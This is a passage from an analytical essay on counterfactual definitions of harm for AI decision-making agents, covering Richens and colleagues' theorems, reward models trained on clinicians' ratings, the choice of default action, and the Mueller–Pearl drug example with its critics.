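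Monotonicity is more useful when the hospital can assume it for one treatment but not for another. If doctors know that treatment 1 either cures a patient or has no effect, it scores 0.8 at every λ, while treatment 2 still scores 0.8 − 0.2λ. The worst-case agent then gives treatment 1, as a harm-averse agent with the full causal model would.

Survival rates can refute this assumption only if some group of patients does worse with the treatment than without it. If somebody swapped the labels on the two bottles, survival rates would not reveal the swap, and the agent would keep giving the drug labelled treatment 1.

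## A health assistant trained on clinicians' feedback

Clinicians often know things about a drug that survival rates don't show, and an agent might learn them from clinicians' ratings of its decisions. Many AI systems get their objectives in roughly this way. People rate the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system is trained to get high predicted ratings. If the raters dislike needless harm, the system might learn to avoid it without a causal model.

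Richens and colleagues use their Example 4 to argue that clinicians' feedback may not prevent a health assistant from doing harm. An AI assistant manages Alice's health, including her treatments, tests and lifestyle. Its reward depends on her health, its own actions, and feedback from Alice and from clinicians, who compare its actions with standard treatment rules and penalise the harmful ones. The assistant seems safe, so its makers deploy it widely. But by Theorem 4 there is an outcome shift after which its best policy is needlessly harmful, "even if we train to convergence in the shifted environment".

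The argument of Richens and colleagues depends on treating the learned reward as a fixed function, J(a, x, y). Retraining updates the agent's estimates of how often each outcome follows each action, but it doesn't change J. If clinicians in population A have taught the assistant that a death on treatment 2 is worse than one on treatment 1, the assistant will still avoid treatment 2 in population B, where treatment 1 is the harmful drug.

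The designers could describe outcomes in more detail, so that J reflects the harm in both populations. Or the clinicians could keep giving feedback after the population changes.

### Recording the cause of death

In population A, treatment 2 kills some patients through an allergic reaction, which doctors can recognise. Let J be 1 for a patient who lives, 0 for one who dies of the disease and −c for one who dies of an allergic reaction, where c is positive. The average J is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.2c for treatment 2, so the assistant gives treatment 1. In population B, treatment 1 causes the allergic deaths, so the assistant gives treatment 2. It avoids the harmful drug in both populations, which no fixed reward could make it do from the survival data alone.

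However, J penalises all 20 allergic deaths in every hundred patients, although only 10 of those patients would have lived untreated. J therefore matches the harm-penalised utility in population A only if c is λ/2. The half comes from the share of allergic patients who are robust, meaning they would recover without treatment, and that share could be different in another population.

In population C, for example, 20 in every 100 patients are allergic to treatment 2, but all 20 would have died of the disease anyway.

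| Kind of patient | Number | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 50 | lives | lives | lives |
| Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | 18 | dies | lives | lives |
| Not robust, not resistant, allergic | 12 | dies | lives | dies |
| Not robust, resistant, not allergic | 12 | dies | dies | lives |
| Not robust, resistant, allergic | 8 | dies | dies | dies |

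Each treatment saves 30 patients and harms nobody. But the records look the same as in population A, with 20 allergic deaths on treatment 2, so the assistant avoids treatment 2 however small c is.

This causes no extra deaths when the two treatments have equal survival rates. But suppose only 12 patients in every hundred are allergic, all of whom would have died anyway, so that 88 survive on treatment 2. With c = 1, treatment 2 scores 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The assistant still gives treatment 1, so eight more patients in every hundred die than would on treatment 2. An agent with the harm-penalised utility and the correct model would give treatment 2 at any λ above zero.

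J isn't strictly harmful in population C, because treatment 1 harms nobody there, but a small change would make it strictly harmful. Suppose treatment 1 weakens ten of the robust patients, who then die of the disease, and cures ten more of the other patients. Treatment 1 still leaves 80 survivors and 20 deaths from the disease, so the records again match those from population A. The assistant therefore still gives treatment 1, which now harms ten patients, although treatment 2 harms nobody. A reward that favoured treatment 2 on these records would be strictly harmful in population A. Recording the cause of death improves the reward, but Theorem 4 still applies to it.

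Beckers and colleagues would probably object less to J, because on their account treatment 2 harms all 20 patients it kills in population A. On that view, an autopsy can reveal harm without anyone having to determine who would have lived untreated.

Most side effects are harder to attribute than a fatal allergic reaction. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) cites a lung cancer trial in which 67.2% of patients who received pembrolizumab with chemotherapy had severe adverse events, compared with 65.8% in the placebo group. The drug may have caused such events in only 1.4% of patients, or in as many as 34.2% if it prevented them in almost as many others. The higher figure is the share of patients who would have had no such events on the placebo.

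Yan and colleagues study harm that a treatment does through a recorded intermediate effect, such as a drug's toxicity. They ask how many patients who take the drug would have been better off if it had left their toxicity at its untreated level. Even a randomised trial that records toxicity gives only upper and lower bounds on this number.

A drug can also harm patients through one pathway without harming them overall. In one of their examples, half of the patients are ill without the drug. The drug would cure them, but its toxicity makes them ill again. The other half are healthy without it, and the drug damages their health directly but makes up for this through its effect on toxicity. Each pathway harms half of the patients, yet nobody ends up worse off than without the drug. A reward that penalises toxic reactions can therefore steer an agent away from a drug that harms nobody on the counterfactual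 comparative account.

### When clinicians know the new population

Now suppose the assistant sees only the drug and whether the patient survived, but clinicians in population B give its decisions new ratings. They know that the drugs have swapped roles. When a patient dies on treatment 1, the clinicians judge that the patient had a 50% chance of surviving without treatment and subtract λ/2. When a patient dies on treatment 2, they subtract nothing. A reward model trained on their ratings will differ from one trained in population A.

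| Outcome | Reward learned in population A | Reward learned in population B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives on either treatment | 1 | 1 |
| Dies on treatment 1 | 0 | −λ/2 |
| Dies on treatment 2 | −λ/2 | 0 |

In each population, the expected reward equals the expected harm-penalised utility, so the assistant chooses the harmless drug. Theorem 4 doesn't rule this out, because J is no longer fixed. The assistant still maximises an ordinary average of rewards, but those rewards depend on the clinicians' knowledge of the coupling.

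We could keep J fixed by making the clinicians' rating part of the outcome y. Theorem 4 would then apply again, but an outcome shift could change how clinicians rate decisions as well as how patients respond to drugs. The harmful shifts would be those in which the ratings no longer reflect harm. If the ratings were accurate on average for every action in every population, the assistant would in effect maximise the harm-penalised utility, and by Theorem 2 it would never be strictly harmful. Whether the assistant in Example 4 is safe therefore depends on how well the clinicians understand the new population.

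Richens and colleagues could reply that this only moves the problem from the agent to the clinicians. Clinicians who know only the survival rates have no grounds for rating populations A and B differently. They also need to know how the drugs work or which patients are allergic. I think Example 4 still shows that someone has to know about the coupling, though it doesn't have to be the agent.

The clinicians don't all have to be right, either. Suppose a share q of the clinicians in population B know about the swap, and the others rate decisions as if they were in population A. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 − 0.1λq and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ(1 − q), so the assistant gives treatment 2, the harmless one, if q is above one half.

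The same calculation shows a danger in deploying one assistant everywhere. If its makers pool the ratings from both populations, and only a tenth of the ratings for each drug come from population B, the effect in population B is the same as setting q to 0.1. The assistant gives treatment 1 there even though every clinician in that population has rated the treatment correctly. The makers can prevent this by recording which population each rating comes from and letting J depend on it.

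### What the agent reasons about and what its objective scores

An assistant trained on good raters' feedback can avoid harm without ever working out what would otherwise have happened to a patient. Richens and colleagues title their section on these theorems "Counterfactual reasoning is necessary for harm aversion", but the theorems concern what the objective scores, not how the agent reasons.

An agent can also reason about counterfactuals without being averse to harm. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that use their own intentions as evidence. Suppose a doctor's first choice of drug responds to some unrecorded sign in the patient and tends to be wrong. An agent with the same habit can notice which drug it was about to give, and estimate how patients who prompt that choice would do on the other drug. The best policy that uses this information performs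 at least as well as the best one that ignores it. In one case, the agent should always go against its intention. But the agent still maximises ordinary expected reward, so if its reward is survival, it is indifferent between treatments 1 and 2.

At least one AI developer, Anthropic, asks its model, Claude, to consider counterfactuals when weighing harm. Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, lists factors that affect how much weight to give a potential harm. One is "The counterfactual impact of Claude's actions", with a request for freely available information as the example. Whether Claude is the proximate cause is a separate factor, so a harm that would have happened anyway can still count against an action. Anthropic also tells Claude not to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

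OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimization means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. That description doesn't mention what would have happened otherwise.

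### Harm over a sequence of treatments

A health assistant makes many decisions about the same patient. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, the value Q of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of what follows. The Bellman equation expresses this, and Richens and colleagues add a penalty for harm at each step:

Q_λ(a, s) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | a, s) · [R(a, s, s′) − λ · h(a, s, s′) + γ · Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) · Q_λ(a′, s′)]

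Here s is the patient's current state, s′ is the next state and R is the reward. The policy π gives the probability of each later action, and the discount factor γ, usually below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The harm is

h(a, s, s′) = Σ_s* P(S′_ā(s) = s* | a, s, s′) · max{0, R(ā(s), s, s*) − R(a, s, s′)}

where ā(s) is the treatment that the standard rules prescribe in state s. This is the earlier harm formula with the next state as the outcome and the reward as the utility. Richens and colleagues suggest using it for an agent that chooses treatments for major depression, for which other researchers have already learned a causal model.

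The equation misses harm that takes more than one step to appear. Suppose a new drug relieves depression as well as the standard treatment for one month, but makes every treatment ineffective the next month. A good month has a reward of 1 and a bad month 0. In the first month the harm is zero because both treatments give a reward of 1. In the second month it is zero because the standard treatment would no longer help. The agent counts the bad month as a loss of reward, but λ never adds to that loss. Richens and colleagues write that the agent will avoid actions that are too harmful for their benefit, but this holds only for harm that appears before the next decision.

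### A rover and a tractor-trailer

In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) use a longer horizon. They train simulated vehicles to stay within safety limits, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. Developers often raise the penalty for violations until they stop, but if a vehicle starts out too fast to avoid a crash, the penalty keeps rising and training becomes unstable. Vaskov and colleagues therefore penalise only the violations that the agent causes or makes worse.

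They compare the agent with a default policy, which is to brake as hard as possible while steering sensibly. At each state that the agent visits, the training program reruns the next four or five steps under the default policy with the same random noise. A learned function estimates what would happen after that. If g is the agent's worst violation and g* is the estimate of the default policy's, the harm is

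max{0, g − max{0, g*}}

Both numbers are negative when the vehicle stays within the limit. Because of the inner maximum, the agent doesn't have to keep as wide a margin as the default policy would. Vaskov and colleagues require the expected harm to be zero instead of choosing a value of λ, and the training method adjusts the penalty to approach that target.

In one test, a rover drives along a U-shaped corridor with uncertain road friction. In the other, a tractor parks a trailer whose wheelbase varies and can't be observed. The table gives results for some of the ten methods from 20,000 starting positions. "Size" and "frequency" show whether a method limits how bad the violations are or how often they occur. The success rates cover only the starting positions from which the default policy would have stayed safe.

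| What the method limits | Rover: harm | Rover: success | Trailer: harm | Trailer: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of violations, trained from safe starts only | 5% | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Average size compared with the default, in each state | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| Average frequency compared with the default, in each state | 3% | 89% | 18% | 92% |
| Counterfactual harm, size | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
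| Counterfactual harm, frequency | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |

In both tests, a counterfactual method did the least harm and had the highest success rate, although it was a different version each time. Compared with the best method that uses only averages, it reduced harm from 3% to 2% for the rover and from 14% to 11% for the trailer. The gains are modest, and the paper's table gives no error margins. The extra computation was also modest, adding 5% to training time for the rover and 25% for the trailer.

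The vehicles have an advantage over a health assistant because researchers can repeat a drive from the same starting conditions, which they can't do with a patient's treatment. Vaskov and colleagues also didn't test the agents after an outcome shift, so their results don't bear directly on Theorem 4.

### Simulated HIV patients

Li and colleagues test a penalty that doesn't require reruns. At each step, they subtract β times the harm rate from the outcome, then train an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on the adjusted outcomes. The harm rate is the probability that a patient does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. They calculate it from the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under each action and an assumed correlation ρ between the two outcomes.

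They first ran simulations in which they could compute both potential outcomes. Over 100 repetitions, the harm-averse agent did less harm than random choice, the policy that had generated the data, or an agent that ignored harm. In the simpler of two settings, its outcomes were only slightly worse than those of the agent that ignored harm.

Li and colleagues then used a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly measurements over five years. The agent chose among four groups of drug combinations. These are the results for β = 5:

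| Policy | Average outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.06 | 27% |
| Harm-averse, ρ = 0 | 5.11 | 8% |
| Harm-averse, ρ = 0.5 | 5.09 | 11% |
| Harm-averse, ρ = 1 | 5.25 | 11% |
| Treatment choices in the data | 3.35 | 38% |

The penalty cut the estimated harm rate by 58% to 70% and lowered the average outcome by 13% to 16%. Li and colleagues call the outcome comparable, which seems generous. They had no direct measurement of harm in this dataset, so they estimated it with the same formula that supplies the penalty. The agent's apparent success therefore depends on the assumption used to train it.

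Another problem with the comparison is that the paper gives the policy that ignores harm the same harm rate, 26.8%, at all three values of ρ. By the paper's formula, a fixed policy's harm rate generally changes with ρ. Li and colleagues apparently used a single value of ρ for that policy, which makes it hard to say how much harm the penalty removes.

Because they fix ρ in advance, their agent also has an interventional objective.

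## When another treatment is standard care: how the verdict depends on the default action

Even an agent that knows the coupling exactly can't calculate harm until somebody chooses a default action. In the two-treatment example, treatment 2 is the harmful one because Richens and colleagues compare both treatments with no treatment. That comparison is less natural in a hospital that already gives one of the drugs to everybody.

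If treatment 1 is standard care, 80 of the same 100 patients would live. Thirty of those 80 would die untreated, and 16 are allergic to treatment 2, so giving nothing has an expected harm of 0.3 and giving treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.16. If treatment 2 is standard care, 80 patients would again live, but 40 of them would die untreated and 16 would die on treatment 1.

| Action | Harm if the default is no treatment | Harm if the default is treatment 1 | Harm if the default is treatment 2 |
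|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 |

The patients, the drugs and the coupling are the same in every column. With treatment 2 as the default, giving treatment 1 now counts as harmful. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 and treatment 1 scores 0.8 − 0.16λ, so a harm-averse agent gives treatment 2 at any λ above zero, even though, of every hundred patients it treats, the drug still kills ten who would have lived untreated.

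The default also matters when the treatments have different survival rates. Suppose treatment 2 still has a survival rate of 80%, but treatment 1's rate varies with the proportion of patients who resist it. A utility maximiser prefers treatment 1 when its survival rate is above 80%. With λ = 1, a harm-averse agent prefers it above 70% if the default is no treatment, above about 67% if the default is treatment 1, and above about 89% if the default is treatment 2. In the last case, the agent would stay with treatment 2 even if treatment 1 saved eight more patients in every hundred.

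Richens and colleagues also allow a random default, which could represent disagreement among doctors. If a share q of doctors give treatment 2 and the rest give treatment 1, the expected harm is 0.16q for treatment 1 and 0.16(1 − q) for treatment 2. The agent then prefers whichever of the original two treatments more doctors already give.

### Doctors, bystanders and golf clubs

In an appendix, Richens and colleagues describe several cases in which a patient dies, and consider what comparison people have in mind when they ask about harm. The table gives the default action they choose for four of these cases. They report only whether the harm in each case is zero, but the model with three hidden traits also gives its size.

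| Case | Default | Expected harm, given the death |
|---|---|---|
| A patient receives treatment 1 | No treatment | 0 |
| Guidelines require treatment 1, but the doctor gives nothing | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| Guidelines require treatment 2, and the doctor gives it | No treatment | 0.5 |
| A bystander with no duty of care gives nothing | No treatment | 0 |

The negligent doctor and the bystander each leave a patient untreated, and both patients die of the same disease. Neither patient was robust, since both died untreated, and treatment 1 would have cured 60% of such patients. The harm is 0.6 for the doctor and 0 for the bystander because only the doctor had a duty to treat. Richens and colleagues say the bystander failed to benefit the patient, which may also be morally reprehensible but isn't harm.

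In the third case, the patient dies of an allergic reaction to treatment 2, the drug that the guidelines prescribe. Richens and colleagues admit that treatment 2 is a tempting default, since the doctor was supposed to give it. They use no treatment as the default instead, because the question is whether receiving the drug harmed the patient, whatever the doctor's instructions were. So the guidelines set the default when the doctor ignores them, but not when the doctor follows them. People may well use the word "harm" in both ways. But an agent choosing a treatment has no question about harm to interpret, and needs to know in advance which default to compare against.

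The same issue arises outside medicine. Suppose Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but decides not to. Bob would have been better off with them, so the counterfactual comparative account, read literally, implies that Alice harmed him. Most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues get this result by making "no gift" the default, because Alice has no obligation to give Bob anything. Her action is then the same as the default, so it does no harm.

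If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, Richens, Beard and Thompson make handing over the clubs the default action. If Alice keeps them, Bob suffers a harm of 1, the full difference in his utility between having the clubs and not having them. The causal model and Bob's utility function are the same in both stories. Only Alice's obligation differs, and the choice of default action accounts for it.

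### The comparison arm of a trial

Richens and colleagues think we can say whether an action was harmful only after choosing a default action to compare it with. They liken the default to the control arm of a trial, which may receive a placebo or an older drug. Whether a treatment was effective also depends on what it is compared with. On their view, the freedom to choose a default is an advantage.

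*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which studies what an AI's behaviour reveals about its beliefs, also defines the harm of a decision relative to a given baseline decision. Koch and colleagues argue more generally that statisticians shouldn't prescribe a utility function, because the choice of function expresses the decision maker's preferences, ethical judgements or legal duties.

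The analogy with a trial explains why a statement about harm needs a comparison, but it doesn't hold when an agent uses harm to choose. Changing the control arm shifts the average effect of every treatment by the same amount, so it never changes which treatment looks best. For example, Treatments 1 and 2 both raise survival by 30 percentage points compared with no treatment, and neither raises it compared with the other, so they tie in both comparisons. But changing the default can reverse which of them is more harmful, as the first table shows, and so reverse the agent's choice.

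### The objection from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, from the same conference, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object that under Richens, Beard and Thompson's definition, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. They imagine a doctor who prescribes a medicine to which the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. They argue that the doctor clearly harmed the patient, but the formula gives zero harm because the obvious default is to prescribe the medicine.

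Richens and colleagues call this a misconception. They claim only that an action does no harm compared with itself, just as a drug has no average effect compared with itself. If treatment 1 were unavailable, giving treatment 2 might be right, but it would still have a harm of 0.1 compared with no treatment. On their view, the default is a baseline for comparison and doesn't have to be the morally preferable action.

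In the expanded journal version of their paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) ask what makes a default legitimate. They see "little purpose to the notion of default" if any action can serve as one. Richens and colleagues set out to determine whether an action caused harm, but on this criticism they determine only whether it caused harm relative to some chosen action. The modeller can also change the result by choosing which causal paths count towards harm.

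This criticism seems right about decisions. An agent can't use the formula to find out whether it is in the doctor's position or the bystander's. Somebody has to make that moral judgement before using the formula to work out its consequences.

The critics' own definition needs a similar judgement. They replace the default action with a default utility, a level of wellbeing below which an outcome can count as harm. In one of their examples, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in parts of Europe where they don't. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the level, and they describe this flexibility as an advantage.

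In a medical example from *Quantifying Harm*, which treatment is less harmful depends on the default utility. Medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either restores full health, with a utility of 1, or kills the patient, with a utility of 0. Suppose surgery kills 1% of patients. If the default utility is 1, medication has an expected harm of about 0.5 and surgery only 0.01, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default utility is 0.5, medication is less harmful, because it causes no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.005.

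The two groups also disagree about whether harm is a moral notion. Richens and colleagues add a robber, Eve, to the story of the golf clubs. Alice, who knew nothing about Eve, kept the clubs, and Eve robbed Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. The definition proposed by Beckers and colleagues implies that Alice harmed Bob, and Richens and colleagues offer this as a counterexample. Beckers and colleagues agree that she harmed him. They say she can do so without being to blame, as a forest fire can.

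Richens and colleagues use a morally neutral notion of harm, so they don't have to settle what Alice owed Bob. But then it is unclear why an agent should give harm more weight than an equal loss of benefit. They appeal to a doctor's special duty not to harm patients, and that kind of duty depends on facts about obligation.

### Comparing with every alternative

One way to avoid choosing a default action is to compare what happened to each patient with what would have happened under every other available action. Beckers and colleagues do this in *Quantifying Harm*, taking a cure as the default utility. Of the 20 patients in every hundred who die on treatment 1, 16 would have lived on treatment 2 and four would have died whatever the doctor did, so treatment 1 harms 16%. Treatment 2 still harms 20%, because Beckers and colleagues count every death on it as harm.

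Richens and colleagues reply that this holds doctors to the best possible action for each patient. Doctors can't see the hidden traits, though the standard might be fair if they could. Medical researchers usually measure a drug's harm against a control group. Doctors call treatment 1 less effective for patients who would do better on treatment 2, and call it harmful only if it is worse than no treatment.

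Anyone who drops the default but keeps the counterfactual comparative account faces a more serious difficulty. Of the 20 patients who die on treatment 2, 16 would have lived on treatment 1, and the other four would have died on either alternative. Both treatments therefore harm 16% of patients. The critics get 20% for treatment 2 only because they also use a different theory of causation.

The tie follows from the definition. Let M be the utility a person would have under whichever action is best for them, and let U_a be their utility under action a. Compared with the best alternative, the action harms them by M − U_a, and the expected harm is

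E[M] − E[U_a]

The first term doesn't depend on the action, so the least harmful action is always the one with the highest expected utility. Without a default, penalising this kind of harm therefore never changes the agent's choice, and the harm-averse agent acts like an ordinary utility maximiser.

Li and colleagues define harm only for pairs of actions in which one does better on average. A person is harmed if the action that is better on average leaves them worse off than the other would have. Under this definition, either treatment can harm patients compared with no treatment, but withholding treatment can't harm them compared with giving either one. The definition doesn't apply to a choice between treatments 1 and 2, since neither does better on average.

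### What the theorems guarantee for each default

Theorem 2 holds for any default action, and Theorems 3 and 4 also allow the default to vary with the context. Objections to using no treatment as the baseline therefore don't affect the proofs.

The proofs show that an agent that maximises the harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful relative to the default action in its own formula, but it can be strictly harmful relative to a different default. For example, if its default is treatment 2, the agent gives treatment 2, even though treatment 1 would have been equally effective and, compared with no treatment, less harmful.

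The default also changes how much benefit an agent with an interventional objective must give up to be safe. In populations A and B, an agent without the coupling must refuse both drugs to be safe relative to no treatment, so 30 fewer patients in every hundred survive. If treatment 2 is the default, the agent can give treatment 2, which does no harm relative to the default in either population and saves as many patients as any other available action. The agent again has to choose between safety and saving more patients if two new drugs each save 90 patients in every hundred, compared with 80 under standard care, but one may kill patients whom standard care would have saved. If it refuses both, ten fewer patients in every hundred survive.

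An agent that works in many settings needs a rule that assigns a default action to each of them. Richens and colleagues write this rule as ā(x) and take it as given. The defaults in their examples are no treatment, a zero dose, an unchanged investment and standard treatment rules. Each choice is reasonable, but Richens and colleagues provide no general method for producing them all.

The choices of default can also conflict. If treatment 2 were standard care, its harm would be zero under the health assistant's default but 0.1 under the default in the paper's opening example. A hospital might prefer standard care as the default because doctors already know and accept its risks. But a harm-averse agent would then be slowest to abandon a bad treatment while guidelines still recommended it.

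## A drug with the same average effect in men and women: is the interventional view enough?

Suppose a hospital has chosen no treatment as its default action. It still has to find out how many patients a drug harms, and a trial alone usually can't show that. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl describe an imaginary drug for a deadly disease. Doctors can see its harm when they combine trial data with the records of patients who decided for themselves whether to take it.

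In the randomised trial, about 49% of patients of each sex survive with the drug and 21% survive without it. After the drug has been on the market for a year, a survey covers 2,000 women and 2,000 men who were free to choose whether to take it, and 70% of each sex did.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survived on the drug | 489 of 1,000 | 490 of 1,000 |
| Trial: survived without it | 210 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 |
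| Survey: survived among those who took it | 378 of 1,400 (27%) | 980 of 1,400 (70%) |
| Survey: survived among those who avoided it | 420 of 600 (70%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |

Mueller and Pearl show that the drug saves 28% of women and harms none, whereas it saves 49% of men and kills another 21%, who would have lived without it. The trial measures only the difference between benefit and harm, which is 28 percentage points for both sexes, so a doctor who saw only the trial would treat men and women alike.

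### How the two sources pin down the harm

The survey alone is weak evidence of what the drug does, because people who want the drug may be sicker or healthier than people who avoid it. But combining the survey with the trial shows how each group would have done with the other choice. Among 1,000 men, for example, 700 would take the drug and 300 would avoid it.

1. In the survey, 70% of the men who take the drug survive, which is 490 of the 700.
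2. According to the trial, 490 of the 1,000 would survive if all of them took it. The 700 takers already account for all 490, so none of the 300 avoiders would survive on the drug.
3. In the survey, 70% of the avoiders survive without the drug, which is 210 of the 300.
4. According to the trial, 210 of the 1,000 would survive if nobody took it. The avoiders account for all 210, so none of the takers would survive without it.

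The drug therefore saves 490 takers and would kill 210 avoiders, and the other 300 men die either way. Of every 1,000 women, 489 would survive on the drug. Since 189 of these are takers, the other 300 must be avoiders. There are only 300 avoiders among the 1,000 women, so the drug can't harm any of them.

| Per 1,000 of each sex | Women who take it | Women who avoid it | Men who take it | Men who avoid it |
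|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 700 | 300 | 700 | 300 |
| Would live on the drug | 189 | 300 | 490 | 0 |
| Would live without it | 0 | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| Number the drug would save | 189 | 90 | 490 | 0 |
| Number the drug would harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 210 |

A quicker argument also shows that the drug must harm some men. If it harmed nobody, giving it to all men would produce at least as many survivors as letting them choose. But 70% of men survive when they choose for themselves, and just 49% would survive if they all took it. So at least 21% of men survive only because they avoid the drug. The figure can't be higher, because no more than 21% would survive if none of them took it.

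The general formula for step 2 is

P(Y_1 = 1 | avoids) = [P(Y_1 = 1) − P(takes it and lives)] / P(avoids)

This gives (0.49 − 0.49) / 0.3 = 0 for men and (0.489 − 0.189) / 0.3 = 1 for women. A matching formula gives the takers' survival rate without the drug.

The harm can be calculated exactly here only because one of the two survival rates in each group is 0 or 100%. With most other figures, the formulas would still give both rates, but the harm would remain uncertain. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, keep the trial results but change the survey so that, of every 100 patients, 20 take the drug and live, 50 take it and die, 10 avoid it and live, and 20 avoid it and die. The harm can then be anything from 0 to 12%. In the journal version of their paper, Mueller and Pearl call the original example "an extreme case concocted" to explain the method.

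A range can still be enough for a decision. Watson and Beckers point out that in the modified example, the 28-point gain in survival is 2.33 times the largest possible harm. A harm-averse doctor with λ = 2 would therefore give the drug without knowing exactly how many patients it harms.

### Harm to a group and harm to a person

Mueller and Pearl use the men's case to argue that doctors need counterfactuals. The statisticians Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud disagree. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of harm. A patient suffers counterfactual harm if they do worse on a treatment than they would have done without it. Interventionist harm happens when a doctor gives a treatment that lowers the patient's expected utility, given the patient's relevant features. The relevant features are those that the doctor can measure before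 treatment and for which it is known whether the treatment helps or hurts on average.

When the outcome is life or death, interventionist harm means treating members of an identifiable group in which the treatment lowers survival. This definition doesn't depend on what would have happened to a particular person, and an experiment can in principle test whether such a group exists.

In a later reply to Mueller and Pearl, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud object that the comparison between the two approaches was unfair. Mueller and Pearl used both data sources to look for counterfactual harm, but only the trial to look for interventionist harm. The survey records what each patient would choose, which the trial leaves out. The drug raises survival from 0 to 70% among men who would take it, and lowers survival from 70% to 0 among men who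 would avoid it. These are ordinary average effects in two groups, and the second one is interventionist harm. A doctor can also use them to identify which men to protect, which the overall figure of 21% does not allow.

Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two approaches always agree in this way. If the trial and the survey together imply that the drug harms someone, they also imply that it lowers average survival among takers or among avoiders, and vice versa. If the trial alone implies that the drug harms someone, it also implies that the drug lowers average survival in the whole population, and vice versa.

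The result follows from the lower bound on harm, which is above zero only when a treatment lowers survival. The survey splits the population into two groups with known survival rates, so the bound is above zero exactly when the treatment lowers survival in at least one group.

### When the two analyses agree

The proof relies on four conditions:

- Patients respond to a treatment in the same way whether they chose it or someone assigned it to them.
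- The trial assigns treatments at random.
- Outside the trial, all patients get the treatment they want.
- The people in the trial and the people in the survey are alike, both in what they would choose and in how they would respond.

To act on the result, a doctor must also be able to ask new patients what they would choose, and the new patients must resemble the earlier ones.

Dawid and Senn think the fourth condition is very unlikely to hold. They cite the TARGET study of osteoarthritis patients, which compared lumiracoxib with naproxen in some centres and with ibuprofen in others. Although the two halves of the study had nearly identical protocols, their patients differed in important ways at the start, and the patients on lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two halves. A trial and a market survey would probably differ more than these two halves did.

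The men's figures are especially sensitive to small changes. If 71% of the takers in the survey had survived instead of 70%, then 49.7% of all men would have taken the drug and lived. But by the trial's estimate, only 49% would live if every man took it. The survey and the trial would contradict each other, and we would have to conclude that at least one condition was false or that the difference was due to chance.

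Even when all four conditions hold, the two analyses are guaranteed to agree only about whether the data prove that harm exists, not about its size. In populations A and B, both treatments raise survival from 50% to 80%, but one harms ten patients in every hundred and the other harms nobody. Neither analysis detects this harm. They therefore agree, as the theorem implies, but an analyst using either one would miss the ten deaths.

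Theorem 4, the impossibility result of Richens and colleagues, is about harm that the data don't reveal, so the agreement result doesn't refute it. A survey wouldn't help with populations A and B either, because Richens and colleagues assume that treatment and outcome have no hidden common causes. Then patients who choose a drug survive at the same rate as patients who receive it in a trial, and their choice gives no further information about their survival on either option. The imaginary drug violates this assumption, since 70% of the men who choose it survive, compared with 49% of those assigned to it.

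If we drop the assumption and treat the patient's choice as part of the context x, the objective can use it like any other recorded fact. But an outcome shift could still produce a population in which the choice is uninformative, and then the agent again could not distinguish A from B.

Sarvet and Stensrud undermine the claim that the men's example requires a counterfactual objective. Whenever the trial and the survey determine the harm exactly, each group must have a survival rate of 0 or 100% either with the drug or without it. The drug therefore can't save some members of a group and kill others. For example, if nobody in a group would survive without the drug, it can't kill anyone who would otherwise have lived.

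A doctor who knows a man's choice therefore has no trade-off to make. The doctor gives the drug to the men who want it, and 70% of all men survive. A utility maximiser and a harm-averse agent both follow this policy, whatever the value of λ. Mueller and Pearl hoped that researchers would find a marker for the men whom the drug would kill, and calculated that such a marker would raise survival to 70%, which the men's own choice already does.

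### The cost in lives

Suppose a man arrives at the hospital unconscious, so the doctor can't ask him anything and knows only that the drug saves 49% of men and harms 21%. A harm-averse doctor gives the drug if 0.49 is greater than (1 + λ) × 0.21, and so withholds it if λ is above 4/3. Dawid and Senn consider a doctor who gives harm three times the weight of benefit (λ = 2). Under that policy, 21% of such men survive instead of 49%, and Dawid and Senn find it difficult to see how anyone could call this ethical.

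The same doctor would give the drug to an unconscious woman, because it harms no women. Yet her chance of survival is the same as the man's, both with the drug and without it. The doctor withholds the drug from the man, raising his risk of death from 51% to 79%, because of how deaths among men would be divided between two groups, neither of which the doctor can identify.

The objection applies to any form of harm aversion. When the outcome is death, a utility maximiser chooses the treatment with the highest survival rate given what the doctor knows. A harm-averse agent with the same information either matches that survival rate or lets more people die. Sarvet and Stensrud say this is perhaps the most serious problem for anyone making population-wide policy.

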